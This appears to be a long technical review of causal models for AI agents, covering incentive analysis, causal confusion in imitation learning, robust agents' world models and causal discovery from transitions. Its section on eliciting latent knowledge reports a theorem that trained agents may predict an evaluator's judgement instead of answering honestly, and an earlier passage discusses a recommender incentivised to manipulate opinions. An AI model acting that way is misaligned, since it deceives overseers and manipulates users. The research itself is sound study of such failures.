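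The graph must also be correct, and sometimes logged data can't confirm the arrows that matter. Suppose the heater sets a radiator's temperature T exactly, and the radiator warms the room. The correct diagram has the path H → T → R′. A mistaken one might have arrows from H to both T and R′ but none from T to R′. Because H fixes T, both diagrams match the data under every policy, but only the correct one shows that the agent could gain by controlling the radiator. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair to argue that analysing incentives requires fully causal arrows.

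One variable can also be a proxy for another. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if an incentive on a second would lead to the same decisions. If a recommender were rewarded for the time people spent on the site, and angry people stayed longer, it might choose the same inflammatory posts as a recommender with an incentive to influence opinions, even if there were no arrow from opinions to its reward.

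### How much designers know

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't compare the strengths of different incentives, is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, and requires the analyst to know the causal structure. But they argue that this structure often follows from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective.

This reply is convincing for arrows into the decision and the utility. The recommender's engineers know which data the algorithm receives and which formula computes its reward. But they can't tell from the design whether posts change people's opinions, because that is a fact about people. This is a good reason to prefer redesigns that remove an arrow the engineers control. If they remove the arrow from later opinions to the utility, the incentive is absent whether or not posts affect opinions.

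The criteria also cover only a single decision. For an agent that acts many times, an analyst can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then can't say which action an incentive belongs to. Systems with several learning parts are harder to analyze. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor maximizes the critic's score, and in the diagram no path runs from the action through the state to that score. By the single-decision criterion, the actor therefore has no incentive to control the state. Yet it behaves as if it had one, because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to reward. Everitt and colleagues say the criterion is safe to use when no other part of the system adapts to the change being analyzed.

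### Adding memory and limits

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends these models to decisions that recur. Its models can limit the available actions so that, for example, a consumer can't spend more money than they have. They can also leave some starting variables without an equation or a probability distribution, which lets an analyst use the results of one model as the starting values of another. A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time, with one variable that sets how much future utility counts.

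Splitting a model can make it much easier to solve. Suppose the earlier and later halves each have 1,000 possible policies, so a full search compares a million combinations. If the halves share one variable with ten values, an analyst can solve the later half once for each value and then solve the earlier half, which takes only 11,000 comparisons. This always works if the shared variable is d-separated from the later utilities, given the later decisions and what the agent observes when it makes them, but it may also work in other cases. In a model of household spending, savings may be enough to connect one year to the next. But if people get used to high spending and enjoy the same amount less the following year, the halves must also share the earlier spending.

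The extension also makes memory explicit. Solutions to partially observable MDPs usually assume that the agent keeps track of everything relevant in its history. In Benthall and Lujan's models, the agent remembers only what the diagram provides for, and memory can itself be a decision. In one example, a consumer can pay to remember past income more accurately. The four-node graph of Déletang and colleagues also included memory, but the trained agent's rule for updating it was already fixed.

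### Questions nobody can check

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to study whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly. In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. The developers can't reward correct answers about something they can't see, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

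Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it. A *truthful* answer gives the variable's real value, while an *honest* one gives the value the agent considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues prove that for sufficiently capable and well-informed agents, in suitable environments, the truthful answer and the honest answer are the same. Rewarding correct answers to questions the developers can check might therefore seem a good way to train honesty.

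However, different behaviours can earn the same reward. Suppose the heater's agent also reports the room temperature, and an engineer checks its answers against a thermometer that is accurate throughout training. An agent that reports the room's real temperature and one that predicts the thermometer reading get identical rewards during training. Their answers differ only later, when sunlight heats the thermometer and its reading is too high.

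The paper's impossibility theorem generalises this. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally across all situations will predict the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly.

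The theorem shows that an agent with a perfect training record can still be dishonest, but not how likely this is. It also does not rule out methods that favour honest agents by examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. An advanced system might not have a variable that corresponds to the question, and it is then unclear what an honest answer would be.

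## Finding out what drives an agent's actions

In an influence diagram, the link from O to H means only that the agent can read the outdoor thermometer. Whether a trained agent uses the reading depends on its policy, and if the policy is a neural network, nobody can find out just by reading the code.

A log of the agent's behaviour may not settle it either. Suppose every logged step starts with the room at 20 degrees. The heater's usual policy is to switch on whenever the room would otherwise fall below 18 degrees. From 20 degrees, that happens when it is colder than 10 degrees outside. A second agent ignores the room and switches the heater on whenever it is colder than 10 degrees outside. The two agents produce identical logs, but only the first has an arrow from R to H. To tell them apart, someone has to cool the room to 17 degrees on a mild day (O = 15). The room would then fall to 16.6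 degrees without heating, so the first agent switches the heater on and the second leaves it off.

### Experiments in a simulator

Déletang and colleagues developed a method for this kind of question that combines a trained agent, a simulator and a causal model that the analyst writes. The analyst first watches the agent and picks a few features that might explain its behaviour, then draws a graph of how they could be connected. The simulator supplies the data for the graph. The analyst can pause a run to change something, rewind it to an earlier moment, or branch it by starting two versions from the same moment with the same random seed and changing only one of them. The analyst doesn't need to look inside the agent's network.

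One of their six use cases is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the mazes the agent normally sees, the type of floor goes with the side the pill is on. An agent that reliably finds the pill could therefore be following the pill or the floor. The graph has four arrows:

- from a confounder to the pill's side and to the floor, because whatever generates the mazes ties the two together;
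- from the pill's side and from the floor to the agent's choice of left or right.

Déletang and colleagues compared two agents. They estimated how often each went left when the pill happened to be on the left, and how often it went left when they placed the pill there regardless of the floor.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when someone places the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |

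The first measure does not distinguish between the agents. The second shows that B follows the pill, while A goes left only slightly more than half the time.

The difference between the two rows comes from how they weight the floors. For the first row, the formula is

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | pill left, floor) × P(floor | pill left)

where the sum runs over grass and sand. For the second it is

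P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | pill left, floor) × P(floor)

This is the *adjustment formula*. It works here because the only misleading path between pill and choice runs from the pill back to the confounder, then forwards through the floor to the choice, so conditioning on the floor blocks it. Placing the pill by hand doesn't affect the floor, so the formula weights each floor by its overall probability.

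The formula also shows how A behaves in mazes where the pill isn't on the side that normally goes with the floor. Suppose the two floors are equally common, and a pill on the left normally comes with only one of them. On that floor A goes left with probability 0.996. Since the average over both floors is 0.536, A must go left with probability only about 0.08 on the other floor, even though it can see the pill on the left. An ordinary log has no mazes of this kind, so the analyst can't apply the formula to the log alone and needs the simulator to build such mazes.

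### Memory, leaders and followers

Another experiment tests whether an agent stores information in its internal memory or in its surroundings. The agent can see only a small area around itself. A patch of grass or sand at the start indicates whether the reward is to the left or the right, and the agent then has to walk down a corridor before turning. It could keep this cue in memory, or it could walk along the left or right wall and turn to whichever side it is on, so that its position stores the cue.

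Both strategies find the reward, so success rates can't distinguish them. After three steps, Déletang and colleagues pushed each agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. One agent still turned the right way, so it must have kept the cue in memory. The other tended to follow the wall it had been pushed to, which led it to the wrong side. In the graph, the push replaces the equation for the agent's position, which separates the path through position from the path through memory.

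A third use case has two agents, one red and one blue, that always step left or right together. One leads, stepping left half the time, and the other imitates it. Observing their steps doesn't show which agent leads, because the graphs red → blue and blue → red are Markov equivalent. Forcing blue to step left distinguishes the two graphs, since red then always steps left if blue is the leader, but only half the time if red is.

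An analyst can also use rewinding to ask about a single run. In another maze, either a left or a right gate opens at random, and the agent can collect a red or a green reward. Suppose the agent goes through the right gate and takes the red reward. To find out what it would have done had the left gate been open, the analyst keeps what the run has revealed about the agent, changes the gate and observes what the agent does. This is a counterfactual question, and probabilities for the agent's average behaviour may not be enough to answer it.

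These experiments depend on the analyst's choice of variables. If agent B were following a shadow that the pill casts, placing the pill would move the shadow too, and the result would still be 0.996. An analyst whose graph had no node for the shadow would attribute the agent's behaviour to the pill. The experiments also took place in small mazes, where an analyst can think of most of the plausible explanations. That is much harder in a large environment.

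Some of this work can be automated. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that gives an agent sequences of instructions in a simulator and works out from the results when each action is possible and what it changes. The paper's example is a delivery robot that has only encountered blue crates. A learner using only the robot's log might conclude that a crate has to be blue to be delivered. A query with a crate of another colour shows that colour makes no difference. A user has to supply the vocabulary, and the method covers only environments that are fully observable, unchanging and free of chance.

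Researchers can also intervene inside the agent. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines a network that looks for cheese in mazes, and replaces some of the network's internal activations with those from a different maze. The network's behaviour hardly changes if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but changes significantly if it is somewhere else. This suggests that those activations carry the cheese's location to the parts of the network that choose a direction.

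### A brake light that causes braking

An agent that learns by copying another can end up with arrows that the original doesn't have. In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is already on. The second can't rely on the light, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

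Something similar could happen with a copy of the heater's agent. Suppose the expert changes the setting in only one step out of 20. A network that gets the previous setting as input can repeat it and match the expert 95% of the time. But if this network takes over while the heater is off, it will never turn the heater on.

De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, or causal confusion. In their graph, the previous state and action affect everything the expert observes now. Some of those observations affect the expert's next action, and the rest are *nuisance variables*, such as the brake light. A nuisance variable can still predict the action in the recordings because both depend on the previous state and action. Once the copy is in control, these result from its own behavior instead of the expert's, so the association may no longer hold.

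They tested this on five simulated tasks, including three Atari games, by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra number better predicted the expert's actions in recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored lower when it played.

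Another group's results from a realistic driving game show the same pattern. Both networks received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's recent path.

| | Without the recent path | With the recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

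The network with more information made better predictions but drove worse, so an engineer who chose between the two networks by testing them on recordings would pick the wrong one.

### Searching for the right arrows

If there are n observed variables and each may or may not affect the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to learn a policy for every graph by blanking out a random set of variables at each training step and giving the network a list of which ones were missing.

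They then used interventions to choose among these policies, in one of two ways. If an expert was available, they ran a mixture of the policies, found the states where the policies disagreed most and asked the expert what to do there. If not, they let one policy at a time complete the task and recorded its total reward. Pong had 30 variables, which gives more than a billion graphs, so they couldn't test each one. Instead they assumed that including a variable raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, and estimated those amounts by linear regression.

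On two control tasks, MountainCar and a one-legged robot called Hopper, the reward-based search found the correct graph and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. Another method, which matches the expert's whole trajectories, needed about 1,500 attempts on Hopper. In Pong and one other Atari game, the search did as well as a network that had never seen the extra number. It helped less in the third game. Asking the expert worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict the score.

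The search also needs variables that separate causes from nuisances. When de Haan and colleagues recombined MountainCar's variables so that each mixed several quantities, average reward fell from −137 to −145 with the reward-based search, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They had not yet tried the method on realistic driving.

A check on MountainCar showed that an algorithm relying on faithfulness would not find the correct arrows from the recordings alone. The check used two variables that affected the expert's action and one nuisance variable. Each carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action. Once the previous state and action were known, none carried more than 0.03 bits, and the nuisance variable carried the most. The algorithm would therefore delete all three arrows, including the two real ones. This happens because the past fully determines the car's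 current position and speed, so they add no information once the past is known, even though the expert responds to them.

### Is the problem really causal?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that the failures of cloning come from too little data or an unsuitable network, rather than from confounding. *Covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs an agent meets in use and those it trained on, makes these failures worse. The supposed confounder is the previous state and action, and nothing is hidden in these experiments. Cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent that policy.

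Feedback produces the shift because a cloned driver's small mistake puts the car in a position the expert was rarely in, where the next mistake is more likely. If the copy errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the worst-case loss grows as T²ε rather than Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 instead of 0.1. The DAgger algorithm avoids this by repeatedly asking the expert what to do in the states the copy reaches. Spencer and colleagues propose correcting the shift with a simulator instead, provided the expert's recordings include, at least occasionally, every state the copy will visit.

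They also found that plain cloning did well on common benchmarks. On Hopper, for example, the expert averaged 3,554 and its clone 3,258, a gap smaller than the variation in the clone's own scores. When they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning, they got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks.

Their diagnosis fits the brake light example. Recordings of a driver include moments when a pedestrian has just stepped out and the light is still off, which show that the driver responds to the pedestrian. These moments are a tiny share of the data because most frames with braking follow other frames with braking. More of them would help a network learn to ignore the light. But whatever the cause, the graph for a network that relies on the light has an arrow from the light to the brake, and the driver's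 graph doesn't. Changing the light while keeping the road the same would reveal this difference.

The two sides agree about hidden causes. Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if something unrecorded affects both the observations and the expert's actions. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as a separate problem from causal confusion, which concerns variables the learner can see. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise explains that when part of the expert's context is hidden, observed associations don't show how the expert's action would change if someone set the current state.

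Work from the second half of 2026 still uses both descriptions. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) lists causal confusion as a problem related to covariate shift. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends diagnosing imitation failures by looking at data coverage, the length of the history given to the network, training choices and shift in deployment. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole family of failures a "standing hazard" of imitation learning.

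Guo and colleagues also describe a new case, in which a large, fixed model controls a robot and a human operator takes over when the model goes wrong. A small network learns a correction to add to the large model's action. If the model would move the arm three centimetres and the operator moves it five, the correction should be two. They prove that if the small network is shown the large model's action, its task is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The network can copy the three from its input and subtract it, but it still has to work out the five from the camera images, which is too much to learn from a few takeovers.

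In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time without corrections and 95% with corrections from a small network that wasn't given the large model's action. When the network was given that action, the success rate fell to 40%, although the pad covered more of the target on average than without corrections. Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data removes this shortcut, but their proof shows only that the small network's task is an ordinary cloning problem, which more data could still make easier. The practical advice is to leave out the misleading input, as in covering the dashboard.

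### What a robust agent must have learned

Agent A and the driver who relies on the brake light both fail when someone changes their surroundings. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment, its policy must contain the information in a causal model of that environment.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to keep its utility high when the world changes, an agent has to take account of how the utility's parents affect the utility, how their own parents affect them, and so on back through the graph.

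The theorem describes the task with an influence diagram that has one decision and one utility. It relies on these assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect any of the environment variables that influence the utility. Classifying images meets this condition, but controlling a heater doesn't.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so that at least some changes call for different behaviour.
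- The agent copes with every *local intervention* on the environment's variables and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value or adding two degrees.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, but has no chance to retrain.

If the agent's policy is optimal under all these changes, then for almost all such diagrams the policies determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, such as ones that make a variable affect how much the utility fluctuates but never its average.

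We can work out a probability from an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent decides whether to issue a frost warning without observing the sky, and earns a point if it warns before a frost or stays silent before a frost-free night. We tell it that the sky will be clear with probability q, and that otherwise someone will prevent frost. If frost follows a clear sky with probability p, the total probability of frost is q × p, and an optimal agent warns when this exceeds one half. If we raise q gradually and the agent starts to warn at 0.625, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If we repeat the test with a cloudy sky and the agent starts to warn at 0.833, frost follows a cloudy sky with probability 0.6. Because the two probabilities differ, we can conclude, without observing the sky or any frost, that the sky affects frost and the graph needs an arrow from sky to frost.

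Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents with limited *regret*, the amount by which their expected utility falls short of the best possible. The policies of these agents determine an approximate causal model. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Weak arrows may be missing from the model. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good policies for all these changes.

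Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, as in the heater example. They also show how to apply it to partially observable MDPs.

### What this says about a particular agent

To apply the theorem to an actual agent, we would need to know that the agent adapts to all the changes the theorem requires. Nobody can test them all, and good performance in ordinary conditions isn't evidence that the agent would adapt. Agent A, for example, found the pill almost every time until someone moved it. If an agent adapts to fewer changes, Richens and Everitt expect it to have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

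The theorem implies that an agent whose policy doesn't contain an accurate causal model must do badly under at least one of the changes, which is a reason to look for that change before deployment. But one failure doesn't prove that an agent has no causal model, because it may have a good model and plan badly.

The theorem also concerns a different graph from the one in the pill experiment. Déletang and colleagues wanted to know which variables affect an agent's action. Richens and Everitt show that how the variables in the *environment* affect one another can be worked out from a robust agent's policies. An engineer who wants to know whether the heater's agent uses the outdoor thermometer still has to change the reading and watch the heater.

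Even for a robust agent, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could calculate a model from the agent's policy, or the policy from the model. Richens and Everitt call the two "informationally equivalent". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem, but says the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Finding out whether a network has something like a model inside it requires experiments on its activations, as with the cheese.

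The 2025 theorem is about new goals rather than new environments. The agent can see the full state, and it can pursue sequences of goals, such as cooling the room to 15 degrees and then warming it to 22. If it fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent on sequences of up to n goals, its policy determines each transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

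For a transition with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle 51 goals in a row, the error is at most 0.1. If δ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.14, so even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot if it can pursue long sequences of goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they proved that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

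An agent needs more causal knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. Suppose the heater's state includes both the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading at the same moment. To reach any target in its usual room, the agent only needs to predict how the two will change, and those predictions usually don't determine which one causes the other. If someone tells it there is a match under the thermometer, it needs to know that the room affects the reading and that the reading doesn't affect the room.

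## How a graph is learned from an agent's transitions

An engineer who has an agent's log but no diagram of its environment can try to infer the arrows with a causal discovery algorithm. For the heater, the algorithm would take thousands of rows of temperatures and heater settings and, ideally, return the arrows we drew by hand.

### Deleting lines one test at a time

The PC algorithm, which Spirtes and Glymour introduced in 1991, is a standard method. Averin and colleagues describe it roughly as follows:

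1. Join every pair of variables with a line that has no arrowhead.
2. Test whether each joined pair is independent, first without conditioning on anything, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. If a test finds independence, delete the line and record which variables separated the pair.
3. Find every chain X – Z – Y in which X and Y aren't joined. If Z wasn't among the variables that separated X and Y, then Z must be a collider, so draw X → Z ← Y.
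4. Give each remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle. Leave the other lines undirected.

Suppose the agent sets the heater by tossing a coin, and each trial starts at a random room temperature unrelated to the weather. The graph starts with ten lines, one between each pair of the five variables in a step. O, R and H are independent of one another, so the three lines between them are removed. Given R′, none of them is associated with the reward, so their three lines to the reward are removed too. The remaining four lines connect R′ to each of the other variables. O and R were separated without conditioning on R′, so R′ is a collider between them, and both lines point to R′. The same reasoning gives an arrow from H to R′. The last line must point from R′ to the reward, because the opposite direction would make R′ a collider between O and the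 reward, yet conditioning on R′ separated those two.

The algorithm found every arrow without using dates, but only because several independent causes meet at R′. If the log had only H, R′ and the reward, the algorithm would delete the line between H and the reward and leave the other two lines undirected, since H → R′ → reward implies the same independences as its reverse.

One wrong test can cause further mistakes. In a short log, the association between the heater and the reward might be too weak to detect. The algorithm would then delete the line between them before it had conditioned on anything. R′ would not be in the separating set, so step 3 would make it a collider and draw an arrow from the reward to the room temperature. Averin and colleagues warn that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has, and that the original algorithm's result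 can depend on the order of the variables. A later version, PC-stable, fixes the second problem. The PC algorithm also assumes no hidden common causes. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for them and marks the arrow ends it can't determine.

*Score-based* methods rate whole graphs by how well they fit the data, usually with a penalty for extra arrows, and search for the best one. One such method, NOTEARS, turns the search into a continuous optimization problem. *CausalGDP* (2026) uses NOTEARS to find dependencies among an agent's states, actions and rewards.

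### What time order adds

Each transition has a before and an after, which makes the graph much easier to learn. If no variable affects another at the same moment, every arrow must run from the current state or action to the next state, so we only have to find out which arrows exist.

There is also no need to search for a separating set. To test for an arrow from a current variable to a next variable, it is enough to condition on the action and all the other current variables. Any indirect path between the two enters the next variable through one of its other parents, all of which are in the conditioning set. That parent isn't a collider on the path, so conditioning on it blocks the path. Any remaining association must come from a direct arrow.

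This is the main theorem of Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), the method of Wang and colleagues that earlier kept the robot's doors and dropped its clock. In symbols, if sⁱ is a current variable and s′ʲ is a next one, then

sⁱ and s′ʲ dependent, given a and all the other current variables ⇒ sⁱ → s′ʲ

The same holds for the action, given the whole current state. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, also state the converse, that independence means there is no arrow. The converse requires faithfulness.

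The heater has six possible arrows from O, R and H to O′ and R′, so CDL runs six tests. For example, given O and H, the room temperature doesn't help predict the next outdoor temperature, so there is no arrow from R to O′. In a robot task with 23 state variables, a single pair has more than eight million possible conditioning sets, and CDL needs only one of them. But that set is the largest possible one, which is a drawback because, as Yu and colleagues point out, tests need more samples as the number of variables grows.

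Wang and colleagues' proof for the action assumes that nothing in the graph affects the action. In most logs, the policy chooses the action based on the state, but conditioning on the whole state corrects for this if the policy reads only recorded variables. The store manager's hidden stocking errors would still produce misleading results.

### Measuring the dependence

CDL measures dependence by *conditional mutual information*, or CMI:

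CMIⁱʲ = E[ log ( p(s′ʲ | a, s) / p(s′ʲ | a, s without sⁱ) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that a predictor with all the inputs gives to what happened, and the denominator is the probability that a predictor with every input except sⁱ gives to the same outcome. If sⁱ adds no information, the ratio is always 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Suppose that at some outdoor and room temperature the room warms up 90% of the time with the heater on and 10% of the time with it off, and the agent uses each setting half the time. Without the heater's setting, a predictor can only say 50%. The CMI is then

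0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

CMI estimates from real data are never exactly zero, so CDL draws an arrow only if the estimate reaches a threshold. Wang and colleagues used thresholds such as 0.01 and 0.02 during training.

The CMI is an average over the whole log, so rare effects are hard to find. Suppose a robot's arm touches a block in 1% of steps, and in those steps the block's position gives 0.69 nats of information about the arm's next position, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. The CMI is then about 0.007. With a threshold of 0.01, CDL would leave out the arrow from the block to the arm, even though the block stops the arm every time they touch.

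Training a separate predictor for every pair of variables would be too slow. CDL uses one neural network for each next variable and hides inputs as needed:

1. The network turns each current variable and the action into its own list of numbers.
2. It replaces the lists of any hidden inputs with minus infinity.
3. It takes the largest number in each position across all the lists. A hidden input can never supply the largest number, so it has no effect.
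4. A final part of the network turns the result into a probability distribution for the next variable.

If O gives (3, 1), R gives (2, 5) and H gives (4, 0), the combined list is (4, 5). Hiding H changes it to (3, 5). During training, the network predicts from all the inputs, from all but one chosen at random, and from only the parents found so far. Wang and colleagues compute the CMI on data held back from training, because a useless input can seem to improve predictions on data the network has memorized.

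### A reward for finding missing arrows

The log has to include the situations in which the arrows matter. In the robot task, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to collect data, with the reward

r = tanh( τ × Σⱼ log ( p(s′ʲ | s, a) / p(s′ʲ | parents of s′ʲ) ) )

The sum compares predictions from all the inputs with predictions from only the parents in the current graph. The constant τ sets the scale, and tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. A high reward suggests that the graph is missing an arrow. If CDL hadn't yet found the arrow from the heater to the room, the predictor limited to the graph would predict poorly whenever the heater setting mattered. The policy would earn a reward for reaching those situations, and the new data would help CDL find the arrow.

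### Five assumptions

Wang and colleagues list five assumptions, A1 to A5. Each can fail in its own way:

- **A1: the independences in the data match the graph.** This combines the rule that d-separated variables are independent with faithfulness. If two effects cancel, CDL misses a real arrow.
- **A2: the log records the whole state, and the state is Markov.** Suppose the log omits the temperature of the room's thick walls, as in the earlier example, but includes a meter that shows how long the heater ran yesterday. A high reading is a sign of warm walls, so it helps predict the room temperature. CDL would draw a false arrow from the meter to the room.
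- **A3: every variable depends on its own previous value.** Suppose an unrecorded gust of wind rattles a door sensor now and cools the room one step later. The sensor helps predict the room temperature without affecting it. If the sensor's reading depended on its previous value, that earlier value would also help predict the room, which A2 rules out. If the sensor has no memory, nothing rules out the false arrow.
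- **A4: no variable affects another at the same moment or an earlier one.** This excludes redundant variables, such as the room temperature in Fahrenheit. If the log listed it alongside the Celsius reading, neither number would add anything to the other. CDL would delete the arrows from both, and the graph would imply that a room's temperature has no effect on its temperature a step later.
- **A5: given the current state and action, the next variables are independent of one another.** If an unrecorded gust cools two rooms at once, the arrows may all be right, but the model will underestimate how often both rooms are cold together. Neighbouring pixels in a video usually break this assumption too.

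Wang and colleagues consider all these assumptions except A4 and A5 common. For an agent in a real building, A2 seems at least as doubtful as those two, because a log rarely contains everything that affects the next step.

### Three types of variable

CDL uses the finished graph to sort the state variables into three groups. *Controllable* variables are descendants of the action. *Action-relevant* variables are ones the agent can't affect but that are ancestors of controllable variables. All other variables are *action-irrelevant*, and the agent ignores them when it plans. In the heater example, the room temperature is controllable, the outdoor temperature is action-relevant, and a clock on the wall is action-irrelevant.

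In the robot task, the controllable variables are the positions of the robot's hand, its gripper and a movable block. A fixed block and a block that drifts at random are action-relevant because they can get in the way. Three drifting markers that nothing can touch are irrelevant. The agent can't learn a task whose reward depends on an irrelevant variable, such as opening a door only when a clock shows one o'clock. Wang and colleagues expect such tasks to be uncommon.

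A mistake in the graph can put a variable in the wrong group. If CDL missed the arrow from O to R′, it would label the weather irrelevant, and the agent would plan without it. But one correct arrow is enough to keep a variable, so CDL can miss many arrows and still group the variables correctly.

### How accurate were the graphs?

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in simulated environments where they knew the correct graph. The chemical environment has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. When the agent changes one object's colour, the colours of its descendants in a hidden graph also change. They used three graphs: a collider, a chain and a "full" graph with many more arrows.

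| Environment | Possible arrows | Accuracy | True arrows found | Drawn arrows that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 930 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Chemical, chain | 930 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Chemical, full | 930 | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.8% |
| Robot manipulation | 552 | 90.2% | 61.2% | 98.0% |

*Accuracy* is the share of possible arrows that the learned graph correctly includes or leaves out. The robot task has 23 next variables, each with 24 possible parents (the 23 current variables and the action), so there are 23 × 24 = 552 possible arrows. An accuracy of 90.2% means about 54 errors.

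For comparison with the 54, the true graph has 135 arrows. The hand, gripper and movable block have eight coordinates in total. Each depends on those eight, on the six coordinates of the other two blocks, and on the action, which makes 8 × 15 = 120 arrows. Each of the other 15 coordinates depends only on its own previous value, which adds 15 arrows.

A graph with no arrows would therefore be right about the other 417 pairs, an accuracy of 75.5%. A graph in which each variable depended only on itself would score 79.7%, even though it would imply that the robot couldn't move anything. CDL found about 83 of the 135 true arrows, missed about 52 and drew about two false ones.

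Most environments have few of the possible arrows, so a method can get high accuracy mostly by leaving arrows out. The share of true arrows found is more informative here. The arrows in CDL's graph are reliable, but a missing arrow is weak evidence that there is no effect. This is a serious weakness because the missing arrows in a causal diagram represent its assumptions. Most of the arrows CDL missed ran from the fixed and drifting blocks to the robot and the movable block, which rarely touched those blocks.

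Even these results are somewhat optimistic. Wang and colleagues chose each final threshold by comparing the learned graph with the true one and keeping the value that best balanced missed and false arrows. An engineer with a real robot has no true graph to compare with. Wang and colleagues chose thresholds the same way for a rival method, which learns the arrows directly, with a penalty for each one. The rival reached only 84.4% in the robot task, but it ranked the possible arrows better than CDL did. Given a random true arrow and a random false one, it scores the true one higher 89% of the time, compared with 81% for CDL. CDL's advantage in this task therefore depends on having a good threshold.

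### Who collects the data

Wang and colleagues also compared three ways of collecting the same amount of data in the robot task.

| Data-collection policy | Accuracy | True arrows found | Drawn arrows that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for missing arrows | 90.2% | 61.2% | 98.0% |
| Random choice of skills | 89.1% | 59.3% | 94.3% |
| Curiosity | 88.9% | 57.3% | 95.6% |

The curiosity policy earned a reward whenever the model's predictions were wrong. It kept pushing the movable block around, because the block's motion is hard to predict, and neglected the other two. The random policy led to more false arrows. The differences are small (54, 60 and 61 errors), and each figure is an average of only three runs. All three policies also chose among ready-made skills such as grasping and pushing, so even the random one often touched things. We can't infer from this comparison how a policy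 of random motor commands would do.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) describes experiments that recorded teams of expert agents in three simulated coordination tasks, with a fraction σ of the agents' actions replaced by random ones. For the heater, σ = 0.1 would mean that the agent chose the unusual setting 5% of the time in each situation. In every task, errors in the learned graph fell steadily as σ rose, but adding more recordings at the same σ barely helped. Likewise, a longer heater log would barely help if the agent's policy stayed fixed.

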